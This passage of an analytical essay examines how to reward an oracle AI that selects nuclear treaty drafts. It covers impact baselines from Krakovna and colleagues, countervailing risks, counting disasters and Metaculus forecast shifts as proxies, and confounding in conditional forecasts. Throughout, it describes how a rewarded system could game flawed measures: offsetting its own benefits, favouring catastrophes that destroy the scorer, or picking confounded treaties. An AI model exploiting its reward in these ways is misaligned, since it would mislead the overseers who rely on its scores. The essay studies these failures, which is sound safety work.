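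The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the penalty leads the agent to take the dish off the belt.

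The formula R = I_E · (m₀ − m₁) also uses the starting state as its baseline, because m₀ is the forecast at the time of the question. A treaty's purpose may be to stop other people from making changes, for instance when a rival is about to deploy new missiles. But with this baseline, the treaty also gets credit or blame for changes it had nothing to do with. The alternative is the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. In the example below, the treaty helps if the rivalry between two powers grows and does harm if it eases.

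| | Rivalry grows | Rivalry eases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when people ask the question | 2% | 2% |
| Later risk without the treaty | 4% | 1% |
| Later risk with the treaty | 3% | 1.5% |
| Reduction from the starting state | −1 point | 0.5 points |
| Reduction from inaction | 1 point | −0.5 points |

Measuring from the starting state gives the wrong sign in both cases. In the lottery, this doesn't change the order of the 50 drafts, because each baseline subtracts the same number from every result. The baseline does matter if the oracle can also leave its answer blank. Suppose the payment c for a blank or a mismatch is zero, and the treaty in the table is the best on the list. If people measure from inaction, the oracle names the treaty only when it is better than no treaty. If they measure from the starting state, the oracle leaves the answer blank when the rivalry is growing and names a harmful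 treaty when the rivalry is easing.

For a treaty, "inaction" can mean several things. Krakovna and colleagues mention two versions for an AI agent, one in which nobody switches it on and one in which it is on but does nothing. Without the oracle's draft, governments might sign no agreement or negotiate their own. If their own treaty would have lowered the risk from 4% to 3.2%, a draft that lowers it to 3% deserves credit for 0.2 percentage points instead of a full point.

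Penalizing deviations from the inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo the good it has done. In another simulation, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring the penalty. After collecting its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A reward for lower risk alone wouldn't cause it, but people might reasonably add a penalty for disruption, to rule out treaties that prevent war by wrecking trade or breaking up alliances. Every city that survived because of the treaty would then count as a deviation from the baseline, in which that city is destroyed. The highest-scoring draft might protect the cities until the scorer had recorded the benefit and then let the protection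 lapse.

Stepwise inaction avoids this by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent took all its earlier actions and skipped only the latest one. Suppose a treaty brings in inspectors in its first year and scraps missiles in its second. In the second year, the scorer compares the actual world with one in which the inspectors came but the missiles stayed. Each stage counts once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later.

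A direct comparison of this kind misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the agent's earlier action, so the vase is broken there too. The same could happen with a treaty clause, agreed in the first year, that closes a crisis hotline in the fifth. Nothing is different in the first year, and by the fifth the hotline is closed in both worlds.

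Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forwards with no further action and compare them at every later step, giving less weight to the distant future. Adapted to the treaty, with bₖ for the risk in year k without the latest stage and zₖ for the risk with it, the reduction is

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · (bₖ − zₖ)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a stage lowers the annual risk by half a point for five years and raises it by one point from then on. With γ = 0.9, the first five years have 41% of the total weight and the rest have 59%. The result is 0.41 × 0.5 − 0.59 × 1, or about −0.39 points. A scorer that looked only at the third year would record a gain of half a point.

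Krakovna and colleagues found in their experiments that the two better measures of deviation avoided both interference and offsetting when combined with stepwise inaction, though they describe their simulated environments as simplistic. A treaty faces a larger obstacle, because a computer can run a small grid of squares twice, with and without an action, but nobody can do that with international politics. The inaction baselines define the reduction people care about, but they require comparison with a world that no scorer can observe.

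### Risk that moves elsewhere

The treaty that prevents single detonations and makes full war more likely is an example of a familiar problem in health and safety policy. In *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener call the danger a policy aims to reduce the "target risk" and the dangers it creates or worsens "countervailing risks". Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives the example of car airbags. According to US figures from 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. A scorer that counted only adult deaths would have missed the children killed.

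Wiener describes the choices with a curve he calls the risk protection frontier. Each point on it is one of the best combinations of protection against the target risk and the countervailing risk that current methods allow. Making airbags less powerful is a move along the curve, because it spares children but saves fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that spares children and saves more adults moves the whole curve outwards.

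Arms control has similar trade-offs. Taking missiles off alert gives officers more time to recognise a false alarm, which should make an accidental launch less likely. It might also tempt an enemy to strike first in a crisis, before the missiles are ready. If W depends only on accidental launches, the best draft is the one that reduces the risk of those the most, whatever it does to the risk of a deliberate attack. A draft that reduced both risks, perhaps through better warning systems, would get no extra credit for making a deliberate attack less likely.

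Who bears a risk can also change. Whipple points out in *Redistributing Risk* that regulation can transfer danger from one technology or group to another. He cites the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives might have been no safer and had not been studied as much. Similarly, an agreement between two nuclear powers to withdraw missiles from their shared border could move the missiles within range of a third country. The agreement would be considered a success if only the two signatories' risk counted.

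The obvious remedy is to reward a fall in the sum of pⱼ · Lⱼ over a list of disasters, where pⱼ is the probability of disaster j and Lⱼ is the loss it would cause. The oracle would still gain nothing by choosing drafts that avoid a disaster people had left off the list. Wiener argues that policymakers overlook countervailing risks partly because specialised agencies each look after their own kind of danger, and a reward tied to a single event is an extreme form of that specialisation.

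A stricter rule would not let a gain in one place make up for a loss in another. One of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested counts every loss relative to the baseline and ignores the gains. Applied to treaties, it would rule out taking missiles off alert if that even slightly increased the risk of a first strike. Wiener argues against both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects". He wants the largest difference between the target risk removed and the countervailing risk added, while also limiting the combined burden of studying side effects and of getting them wrong. That seems the better rule for treaties too, since almost any serious agreement makes something slightly more dangerous.

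A reduction in risk has to be measured against a baseline. Wiener notes that cleaning up toxic waste adds to workers' risk only to the extent that it is more dangerous than the jobs they would otherwise have had. He thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm overall, but he concedes that this is hard to test, because the data are incomplete and a different history of regulation is hard to model. Testing is harder still for nuclear war, which provides much less data than hazards that injure people every year.

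### Why not wait and count?

A simple scorer could give a reward of 1 for a year without a nuclear disaster and 0 for a year with one. If a treaty lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%, it raises the expected reward from 0.99 to 0.995. The ideal oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke maximises expected reward, so it would rank the drafts correctly by their effect on the annual risk, as far as its knowledge allowed. But the rewards would give people almost no evidence of whether the oracle chose well, and a system trained on them would learn almost nothing.

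If the annual risk is p and the years are independent, the probability of n quiet years in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

People would need 299 years without nuclear war before they could reject an annual risk of 1% at the 5% significance level. A shorter quiet period is consistent with the treaty doing nothing. If the annual risk is 1%, there is about a 45% chance of going 80 years without nuclear war, as the world has since 1945. Those 80 years rule out, at the 5% level, only annual risks above about 3.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute found major disagreements about nuclear risk in its tournament, despite almost 80 years of experience with the weapons.

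An alternative to testing for significance is to calculate how strongly each year's result favours one hypothesis over the other. A quiet year has a probability of 0.995 if the treaty halved the risk and 0.99 if it had no effect, so it favours the successful treaty by a factor of only 1.005. A century of quiet years raises that factor to about 1.7, and reaching 20 takes 595 years. A disaster is twice as likely if the treaty had no effect, which makes it stronger evidence than a quiet year but still far from conclusive, and some good treaties would be blamed for bad luck.

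Repeating the experiment doesn't help much. People would need about 4,700 one-year trials with the treaty and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the treaty cuts annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. Longer trials are more informative. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 26% without the treaty and 14% with it. But detecting that difference would still take around 170 trials of each kind, or some 5,000 years with the treaty and 5,000 without it.

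Counting also favours the wrong treaty in the example with the single detonation and the full war. The chance that nothing happens is 98.85% with that treaty and 97.90% without it. Almost every record of the treaty would therefore show neither event, and the extra deaths would all occur in the 0.15% of cases with a full war.

More frequent events are easier to count. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists two major accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, in over 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. That is roughly one per 10,000 reactor-years, or one every 25 years if 400 reactors are running. Even at this rate, showing at the 5% level that reactors had become safer would take about 75 years without an accident. Minor incidents are far more common, but their number depends on who classifies them. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* gives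 the example of France, where operators report about 12,000 events a year but only 600 to 800 count as "significant" for safety. It also reports critics' complaints that the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) gives crude scores and covers only a fraction of known events.

For nuclear weapons, the equivalent would be to count near misses as a proxy, a measurable quantity that people reward in place of the outcome they want. Many near misses come to light too late to be counted. The prediction-market question *Will there be a nuclear close call or accidental detonation before 2030?* cites the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov, who prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, which the public learned about in 2002. The question is therefore not expected to resolve as "No" until several decades after the deadline. An episode that ended after one year would miss such cases. A treaty that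 required states to report their false alarms would also raise the count, so it would look worse than one that let states keep them secret.

### Disasters that destroy the scorer

A large enough war might also destroy the machine that records W, or the people and institutions that supply it with results. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The forecast is 5%, and the question closes in 2099. If such a catastrophe happens, there will probably be nobody left to award points to the forecasters who predicted it.

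The choice of treaty can depend on how the oracle treats a missing result. Suppose W is 100 if nothing happens and 0 if the scorer records a nuclear event. Draft A carries a 4% chance of a limited strike that leaves the scorer intact, and draft B carries a 10% chance of a full war that destroys it. Neither carries any other risk. If a missing result counts as zero, A has an expected value of 96 and B has 90, so the oracle prefers A. If the oracle has learned only from recorded results, it prefers B, because every record of B shows 100 while the records of A average 96.

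Treating a missing result as zero works here only because zero is the worst value on the scale. If people instead set W to minus the number of deaths, zero is the best value. The oracle then scores -100,000 for a limited strike that kills 100,000 people, but zero for a full war that destroys the scorer. Adding a large enough constant to W fixes this by ensuring that no recorded outcome scores lower than a missing one.

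Forecasts have the same weakness. In his entry on predicting future newspaper articles, Wei Dai warned that the oracle couldn't predict disasters severe enough to disable it or the system that gives it feedback. People might look through its predicted newspapers, find no catastrophe and feel safe without good reason. Another contest entrant proposed asking an oracle to predict crimes, but pointed out that it would miss any crime that disabled it, which could include the most dangerous ones, such as an attack that threatened everyone.

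A commenter answered that the oracle's box could destroy itself if someone tampered with it after an erasure, leaving the oracle with a reward fixed in advance. The entrant objected that a fixed reward still gave the oracle no reason to predict the attack. The commenter then suggested rewarding the oracle immediately as if the attack would happen, and adjusting the reward later if anyone was still there to do so.

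The arithmetic is sound. Let o be the oracle's stated probability of a disaster that would destroy the scorer, and suppose the true probability is 3%. Without the advance payment, only the quiet outcomes bring a score, which is −o² under the squared error, and the best answer is o = 0. With it, the oracle starts with −(1 − o)², the right score if the disaster happens. If it doesn't happen, people add (1 − o)² − o², which brings the total to −o². The expected score is now

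−0.03 · (1 − o)² − 0.97 · o²

and the best answer is o = 0.03, the true probability.

The entrant replied that this might work if people could program the oracle directly to care about its reward signal, but not if they produced it by machine learning. A system that has learned from experience exists only in worlds where its training survived, and in those worlds every prediction of a successful attack was wrong. The advance rewards for correct predictions went to systems that no longer exist, so they did not shape the one people are using. The entrant did see a partial solution. Unless an attack is certain to succeed, some of the surviving records will show a failed attempt, so the oracle can predict a failed attack. People could treat that prediction as a warning, as long as they remembered that the real attack might well succeed.

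Another suggestion in the same exchange uses the missing records as evidence. After an erasure, people decide at random how much to spend on defence that week, and the oracle predicts their decision. Suppose they toss a fair coin to choose between a high budget and a low one, and an attack would destroy the records 20% of the time under the high budget and 80% of the time under the low one. Then 80% of the surviving records will be from weeks with the high budget. An oracle that has learned from these records will predict the high budget with a probability of 80% instead of 50%, and people can detect the danger from that difference.

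The same method could in principle measure a treaty's effect on the chance of a war that would leave nobody to record it. After an erasure, governments would toss a coin to decide whether to adopt the treaty, and the oracle would predict the result. If the treaty lowered the chance of such a war from 10% to 5%, governments would have adopted it in about 51.4% of the surviving records. If it lowered the chance from 1% to 0.5%, the share would be 50.13%, and an error of little more than a tenth of a percentage point in the oracle's forecast would hide the effect.

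## Does a shift in forecasts measure a fall in risk?

Counting disasters could take centuries, but forecasters can say today how likely they think a nuclear detonation is, and say it again in a year. Rothermich's proposal relies on this. Suppose, as before, that governments adopt a draft drawn by lot after an erasure. The result that the scorer records is then

W = m₀ − m₁

which is the fall in the Metaculus median between the question and the end of the episode. If the median for a detonation before some date is 2% at the start and 1.8% at the end, W is 0.2 percentage points.

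Using the median forecast has advantages over counting explosions. The episode can end after a year whether or not anything has exploded, and a program can read both numbers off a website. The median also pools the judgement of many people, who can consider changes that a count would miss, such as a new hotline or the withdrawal of a missile brigade. But even if every forecaster is honest and competent, the median moves for many reasons unrelated to the treaty.

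### Forecasts with a deadline

A forecast with a deadline tends to fall by itself, because less time remains for the disaster to happen. If the annual risk is constant at h and there are T years to go, the forecast should be

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

which is roughly h · T when the risk is small. A forecast of 2% with two years to go corresponds to an annual risk of about 1%. If the first year is quiet, a competent forecaster goes down to about 1%, even if no government has done anything to make the world safer.

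| What governments adopt | Median after one quiet year | W |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.0 point |
| A treaty that cuts the remaining risk by a tenth | 0.9% | 1.1 points |
| A treaty that raises the remaining risk by half | 1.5% | 0.5 points |

The good treaty adds only 0.1 points to a fall that would have happened anyway, and the harmful one still gets a positive score. This doesn't change how an ideal oracle ranks the drafts, but anyone who took a positive W as evidence that a treaty had worked would approve of nearly every treaty. The accident question that Rothermich linked to had a community prediction of 7% and resolved "No", so any treaty scored from that level would have gained seven points by the deadline.

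Real forecasts of nuclear catastrophe grow with the length of the period they cover in much this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave median probabilities of 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. These medians rise by about 0.06 percentage points a year until 2030, 0.07 from then until 2050, and 0.04 after that.

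A poorly designed scoring system could make this decline steeper. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve "Yes" early but can resolve "No" only at the end. Forecasters could exploit this by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site prevents this by scoring the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. The remaining decline is what honest forecasters should produce.

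### News

Forecasts also respond to events. A rational forecaster can't know in advance which way the news will move her, because if she expected to be at 1.5% next month on average, she would already have reason to say 1.5% today. If π is her probability now and π′ her probability after the next piece of news, then

𝔼(π′) = π

and her expected shift is zero. This doesn't mean that her forecast stays still. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how much it should move. They measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes, and uncertainty by π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a single piece of news, the expected movement is

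𝔼[(π′ − π)²] = 𝔼(π′²) − π²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

π(1 − π) − 𝔼[π′(1 − π′)] = 𝔼(π′²) − π²

At every step, the expected squared movement in the forecast equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because the expected next forecast equals the current one, 𝔼(π′) = π. Uncertainty starts at p(1 − p) and ends at zero, so the expected squared movement, summed from a first forecast of p until the question resolves, is p(1 − p).

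Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

For a nuclear question with a forecast of 2%, the expected squared movement is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The square root, 0.14 or 14 percentage points, is an upper bound on the typical size (the root mean square) of the forecast's shift between the time the question is asked and any later scoring date. A treaty that cuts a 2% risk by a tenth moves the forecast by 0.2 points, so the bound is 70 times as large as the treaty's effect.

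It may seem odd that the same forecast should fall steadily and yet have an expected shift of zero. The steady fall happens only in quiet worlds. In the two-year example, there is a 99% chance that the forecast drops from 2% to about 1% after the first year, and a 1% chance that the disaster happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. The average is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

which is where it started. The same rare jump accounts for most of the 14 points. By the time the question resolves, the forecast has moved by 98 points with a probability of 2% and by 2 points with a probability of 98%, and the first case contributes 192 of the 196 squared points.

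Augenblick and Rabin describe the opposite case, in which a politician will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of committing one in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at 12.5%, doubles after each week without a gaffe, and falls to zero if he commits one.

The slide and the jump balance only if the scorer records 100% after a disaster. If it can't, perhaps because the disaster destroyed it, the scorer records only the slide.

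Most of the movement people would see comes from smaller shocks. Suppose the question is about a detonation in some later year, so nothing that happens during the episode can settle it, and the median forecast starts at 2%. There is a 10% chance of a crisis that raises it to 11%, and otherwise it falls to 1%. The expected shift is zero, as it should be, but the standard deviation is 3 points, which is 15 times the effect of the treaty.

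An ideal oracle could ignore this noise, because crises that are equally likely under every draft don't change how the drafts rank. People who wanted to confirm the treaty's effect from recorded shifts in forecasts would need more than 3,000 trials with the treaty and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. That isn't feasible, but detecting the same effect by checking whether a detonation occurred would take about 73,000 trials of each kind. Forecasts are therefore more than twenty times as efficient in this example, provided that forecasters judge the treaty's effect correctly. If they assume that every treaty of this type cuts the risk by a tenth, the median forecast will fall by a tenth whatever the treaty does, and more trials won't reveal the mistake.

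Forecasters also react to a treaty before anyone signs it. If they think a signing is 80% likely and would lower the risk from 2% to 1.8%, their forecast should already be 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.84%. The signing then lowers their forecast by only 0.04 percentage points, a fifth of the treaty's effect. The lottery largely avoids this problem if people record m₀ before the random draw, when the chance that governments will have to adopt any draft is one in a thousand.

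Real forecasters come fairly close to the rational standard, but their forecasts move somewhat too much. Augenblick and Rabin tested more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* applied their measure to the second half of each question's life for 5,335 Metaculus questions, using data from March 2023. Movement averaged 0.0238 and the fall in uncertainty 0.0191, an excess of about 25%, although the test could not rule out rational updating. Forecasts were also less accurate on questions where the community prediction had moved more. This is a reason not to read a large shift as a sign of good information, though it may only mean that harder questions bring more surprises.

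Forecasters' errors may also depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If forecasters react to treaties in the same way, they would give a nearly useless agreement too much credit and an excellent one too little, making the two harder to tell apart.

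### How Metaculus computes the median

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number n gets the weight e^√n, and the community prediction is the weighted median. The accident question had 129 forecasters, so the newest 14 forecasts carry about half the total weight. If those 14 people agree, they more or less determine the community prediction.

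The median can therefore change even when nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% throughout and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction starts at 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins on the second day with a forecast of 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws after the third day. The scorer would record this 20-point fall as a large reduction in risk. Withdrawals like Bailey's are now routine, because by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. This removes stale forecasts but also changes the group whose median the scorer uses.

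The median can also stay the same when most forecasters change their forecasts. Suppose five people with equal weights give 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and after a treaty they give 0.5%, 0.5%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Four of the five have lowered their forecasts, and the mean has dropped from 3.8% to 2%. But the median is 2% both times, so a reward based on the fall in the median would be zero.

The size of the shift therefore depends partly on how the website combines individual forecasts. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes the methods other sites use. Good Judgment Open uses the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, INFER gives more weight to people with good track records, and Manifold and Polymarket are prediction markets, where the price serves as the forecast.

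*Metaculus and medians* discusses the complaint that an expert on Metaculus counts for no more than "some random person". Someone who knew that a treaty's inspection clauses were worthless could bet heavily on it in a market, but on Metaculus they have only one forecast among many. A few absurd forecasts can't easily distort the median, though, which is an important advantage when the true probability is close to zero and one joke forecast of 99% could double a mean.

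The median also reflects fewer independent judgements than there are forecasters. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a new user could have reached the Metaculus top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median. People who do this tend not to return and update, so their old forecasts slow the median's response to news. Metaculus replaced the points system that rewarded this in late 2023, and it now hides the community prediction for the first part of many tournament questions.

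Even a conscientious forecaster has little reason to update a forecast after a modest treaty. Reading the treaty would take hours, and the gain in score would be tiny. On the main Metaculus scale, where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, leaving a forecast at 2% when the right number is 1.8% loses about 0.015 points on average.

### The lowest number on the scale

For much of Metaculus' history, forecasters also couldn't enter very small probabilities. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* describes a scale that stopped at 99% and moved in steps of 1%. In March 2022 the range on most of the site's nuclear questions was 1% to 99%, so the lowest forecast available in 2019, when Rothermich made his proposal, was very probably 1%. Forecasters can't record a fall from 2% to 1.8% on such a scale. If the true risk is 0.4% and a treaty halves it,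 they enter 1% both before and after the treaty.

Metaculus now accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. The minimum is a tenth of what it used to be, but forecasts on some nuclear questions have already reached it. The community prediction for a fatal accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation by 2024 was exactly 0.1%, so even a treaty that made such detonations impossible could not have lowered it.

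### Whose forecast?

Forecasters who study the same evidence can still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Its tournament produced these medians:

| Group | Number of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
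| Experts on nuclear risk | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| General experts on existential risk | 15 | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% |
| Experts in other fields | 45 | 1.4% | 4% | 8% |
| Public | 478 | 4% | 6% | 10% |

If all these groups believed that a treaty would cut the risk up to 2030 by a tenth, the superforecasters' median would fall by 0.05 percentage points, the nuclear experts' by 0.1 and the public's by 0.4. An oracle rewarded for the fall in the median would therefore earn eight times as much if the public made the forecasts as it would if superforecasters did. If a question attracted mostly nuclear experts at first and superforecasters later, the median could also halve without any treaty.

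Much of the disagreement was about which base rate to use. The most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, because there had never been one by the tournament's definition. Other forecasters started from the one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team noted that the choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. The data from a one-year episode wouldn't settle which base rate was right, so the disagreement would affect any score that relied on the forecasts.

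Forecasters may also be estimating what the public will find out. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked experienced Metaculus forecasters whether the United States and China would integrate artificial neural networks into their nuclear command systems by 2028, with public confirmation by 2038. One forecaster put the chance that China would do so at 70% and the chance that the public would then learn of it at 15%, for a combined probability of 10.5%. If a treaty lowered the first probability to 50% but its inspectors raised the second to 60%, the forecast would rise to 30%. The treaty would lose almost 20 points if it were scored by the change in the forecast, even though it had made the practice less common.

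Rothermich's entry about a book on life extension uses a shift in opinion polls instead. Its task is easier because the book is meant to change public support itself, while a forecast of war is only a proxy for the danger. Support for research also doesn't drift towards zero as a deadline approaches. But with 1,000 people in each poll, the difference between two polls has a margin of sampling error of about 4.4 points, so only a very influential book would have a detectable effect. The scorer also can't check the answers to a poll. Metaculus notes that a poll question often has no single right answer, whereas forecasters build up a track record that shows how accurate they are.

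### Forecasts after the invasion of Ukraine

The forecasts made after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 show how hard a real series would be to interpret. On 5 March, Metaculus opened eight private questions to 13 experienced forecasters. By 24 March, their median forecast was a 2% chance that a Russian nuclear detonation would kill someone outside Russia before the end of the year (Metaculus, 2022). They could go below 1% only on the question about full-scale nuclear war. The median was at the 1% limit on four of the other seven questions, and Metaculus reported it as "≤1%" because many forecasters believed the true figure was lower.

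In October, the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. The 2023 Metaculus question about a fatal detonation up to 2025 had a community prediction of 0.3%. Read as one series, these figures suggest the risk had fallen by 1.7 percentage points. A treaty adopted in April 2022 would have received a reward for that fall, which is more than eight times the effect of a treaty that cuts a 2% risk by a tenth.

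But the figures come from different people and concern different events over different periods. The March forecast of 2% over nine months is equivalent to about 2.6% a year, and the October forecast, which covers roughly two years, is equivalent to about 0.7%. Some of that drop must come from the higher death toll in the October question, and some may reflect relief that the first months of the war had passed without a nuclear strike.

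Some forecasters in the tournament thought they were living through an unusually risky period that would last until the end of 2024. Others attributed this view to recency bias and spread the risk evenly over time. The first view implies that the forecast will fall steeply as the dangerous months pass, and the second that it will fall gradually. Because forecasters disagree about how much the forecast should fall simply as time passes, a scorer can't correct for that fall by subtracting a fixed amount per year.

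The scorer would need to know exactly which published figure to use and when to read it. For example, Metaculus' report on the March forecasts gives the chance that Russia would move nuclear weapons to Belarus as 30% in its summary and 35% in its results. That 5-point gap is 25 times as large as the 0.2-point change the treaty is supposed to produce.

### Repairing the measure

The automatic fall is the easiest problem to fix. People could ask about the next twelve months both times. With an annual risk of 1%, the forecast then stays at 1% without a treaty and falls to 0.9% if a treaty cuts the risk by a tenth. However, the two questions cover different years. If people had first asked in March 2022, the forecast would still have fallen once the most dangerous months were over. Asking both times about the same later year, such as 2030, avoids this, but measures the treaty's effect only in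 that year.

Another option is to choose a distant deadline. With T years to go, a quiet year lowers the forecast by about h, and a treaty that cuts the risk by a tenth lowers it by another 0.1 · h · (T − 1). If forecasters expect the treaty to last until the deadline, its effect is the larger of the two once the deadline is more than 11 years away. But nobody knows how accurate such long-range forecasts are. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the author counted only eight questions that could be used to check forecasts made five years before resolution.

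To deal with news, the scorer could subtract the shift on a control question, one that the same events affect but the treaty doesn't. If c₀ and c₁ are the medians on the control question, the result is

W = (m₀ − m₁) − (c₀ − c₁)

Suppose each shift has a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between them is ρ. The standard deviation of W is then σ · √(2(1 − ρ)), which is smaller than σ only if ρ is above one half, so a poorly matched control adds noise. With σ = 3 points and a correlation of 0.9, the noise drops to about 1.3 points, which is still more than six times the treaty's effect.

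A closely matched comparison question would be hard to find for a treaty between the United States and Russia. Forecasts about India and Pakistan would depend on different news. Forecasts about Russia and a European country would depend on much of the same news, but the treaty would probably change that risk too, so subtracting the shift in those forecasts would remove part of the treaty's effect.

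Averaging over many questions helps with errors that affect only one of them, such as a badly worded definition or the departure of a few forecasters. It does less about a war scare, which moves them all together. If k questions each have a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average has a standard deviation of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If σ is 3 points and the correlation is one half, 20 questions reduce the noise to about 2.2 points, and adding more can't reduce it below 2.1.

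A fixed panel would prevent changes in the group from looking like changes in risk. Wehsener and colleagues used a selected team and reported its median, on the grounds that these forecasters had already proved well calibrated. If the panel instead used a mean and let members enter any probability, small changes of opinion would also show up, but one person could have a large influence. On a panel of 13, one member moving from 10% to 2% lowers the mean by 0.6 points, three times the effect of the treaty.

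Together, these repairs would remove the automatic fall and considerably reduce the noise. But they can't separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other events in the same two countries. If an election brings a more cautious government to power in one of them during the episode, forecasters should lower their estimate of the risk between the two. Control questions about other states wouldn't show the same change, so the fall would be wrongly attributed to the treaty.

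## Do forecasts that assume the treaty isolate its effect?

One way to keep other events out of the comparison is to ask for two forecasts on the same day: how likely is war if governments adopt the treaty, and how likely is it if they don't? A probability stated on the assumption that some other thing happens is a conditional forecast. If m_T is the median forecast with the treaty and m_N the median without it, the result is

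W = m_N − m_T

Both forecasts have the same deadline and draw on the same news, so most of the automatic decline and most of the effect of a war scare cancel out.

Conditional forecasts would also be much easier to arrange than a lottery over treaties. Forecasters can give a pair of numbers for each of 50 human-written drafts without any government having to adopt one. After an erasure, a machine would look up the pair for the draft the oracle named.

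### A treaty that does nothing

Suppose relations between two nuclear powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and forecasters can't tell which. The chance of war is 1% if relations are good and 4% if they are bad, whether or not the two governments sign the treaty. They sign it in 80% of the good cases and 20% of the bad ones.

Half of all cases then end with a signature, and relations are good in 80% of those. The correct conditional forecasts are

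m_T = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

m_N = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%

The treaty appears to reduce the risk of war by 1.8 percentage points, although it has no effect. The forecasts are accurate, since in a long series of such cases war would follow 1.6% of signatures and 3.4% of refusals. But a signature is evidence of good relations, which make war less likely. Statisticians call good relations a confounder here because they influence both whether the treaty is signed and whether war follows.

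The table adds three more drafts to the same example. The last column shows how much the average risk would fall from 2.5% if governments adopted each draft regardless of their relations with each other.

| Draft | Signed if relations are good | Signed if relations are bad | Risk with the draft | Risk without it | Apparent reduction | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty treaty | 80% | 20% | 1.60% | 3.40% | 1.80 points | 0 |
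| Declaration of friendship | 95% | 5% | 1.15% | 3.85% | 2.70 points | 0 |
| Inspections that cut the risk by a fifth | 50% | 50% | 2.00% | 2.50% | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| Hotline that cuts the risk by a fifth | 20% | 80% | 2.72% | 1.60% | −1.12 points | 0.50 points |

An oracle rewarded for the apparent reduction in risk would name the declaration of friendship, which only friendly governments sign. It would rank the hotline last, because governments in this example mostly agree to one when they fear each other. The error is several times larger than the effect of either useful treaty, and it doesn't shrink as the forecasters become more accurate.

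The bias would disappear if the forecasters knew the state of relations. They would put the risk at 1% if relations were good and 4% if they were bad, with or without the empty treaty. People could therefore ask for forecasts with and without the treaty for each state of relations, and average the differences. But they would have to do this for every confounder, including those they haven't thought of. Governments know things about their own intentions that forecasters don't, and signing a treaty reveals some of them.

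### The dispute over futarchy

The same flaw has caused a long argument about futarchy, a system of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders in conditional prediction markets bet on some measure of welfare under each policy, and the government adopts the policy with the better forecast. The organisers cancel the bets on any policy the government doesn't adopt and return the money.

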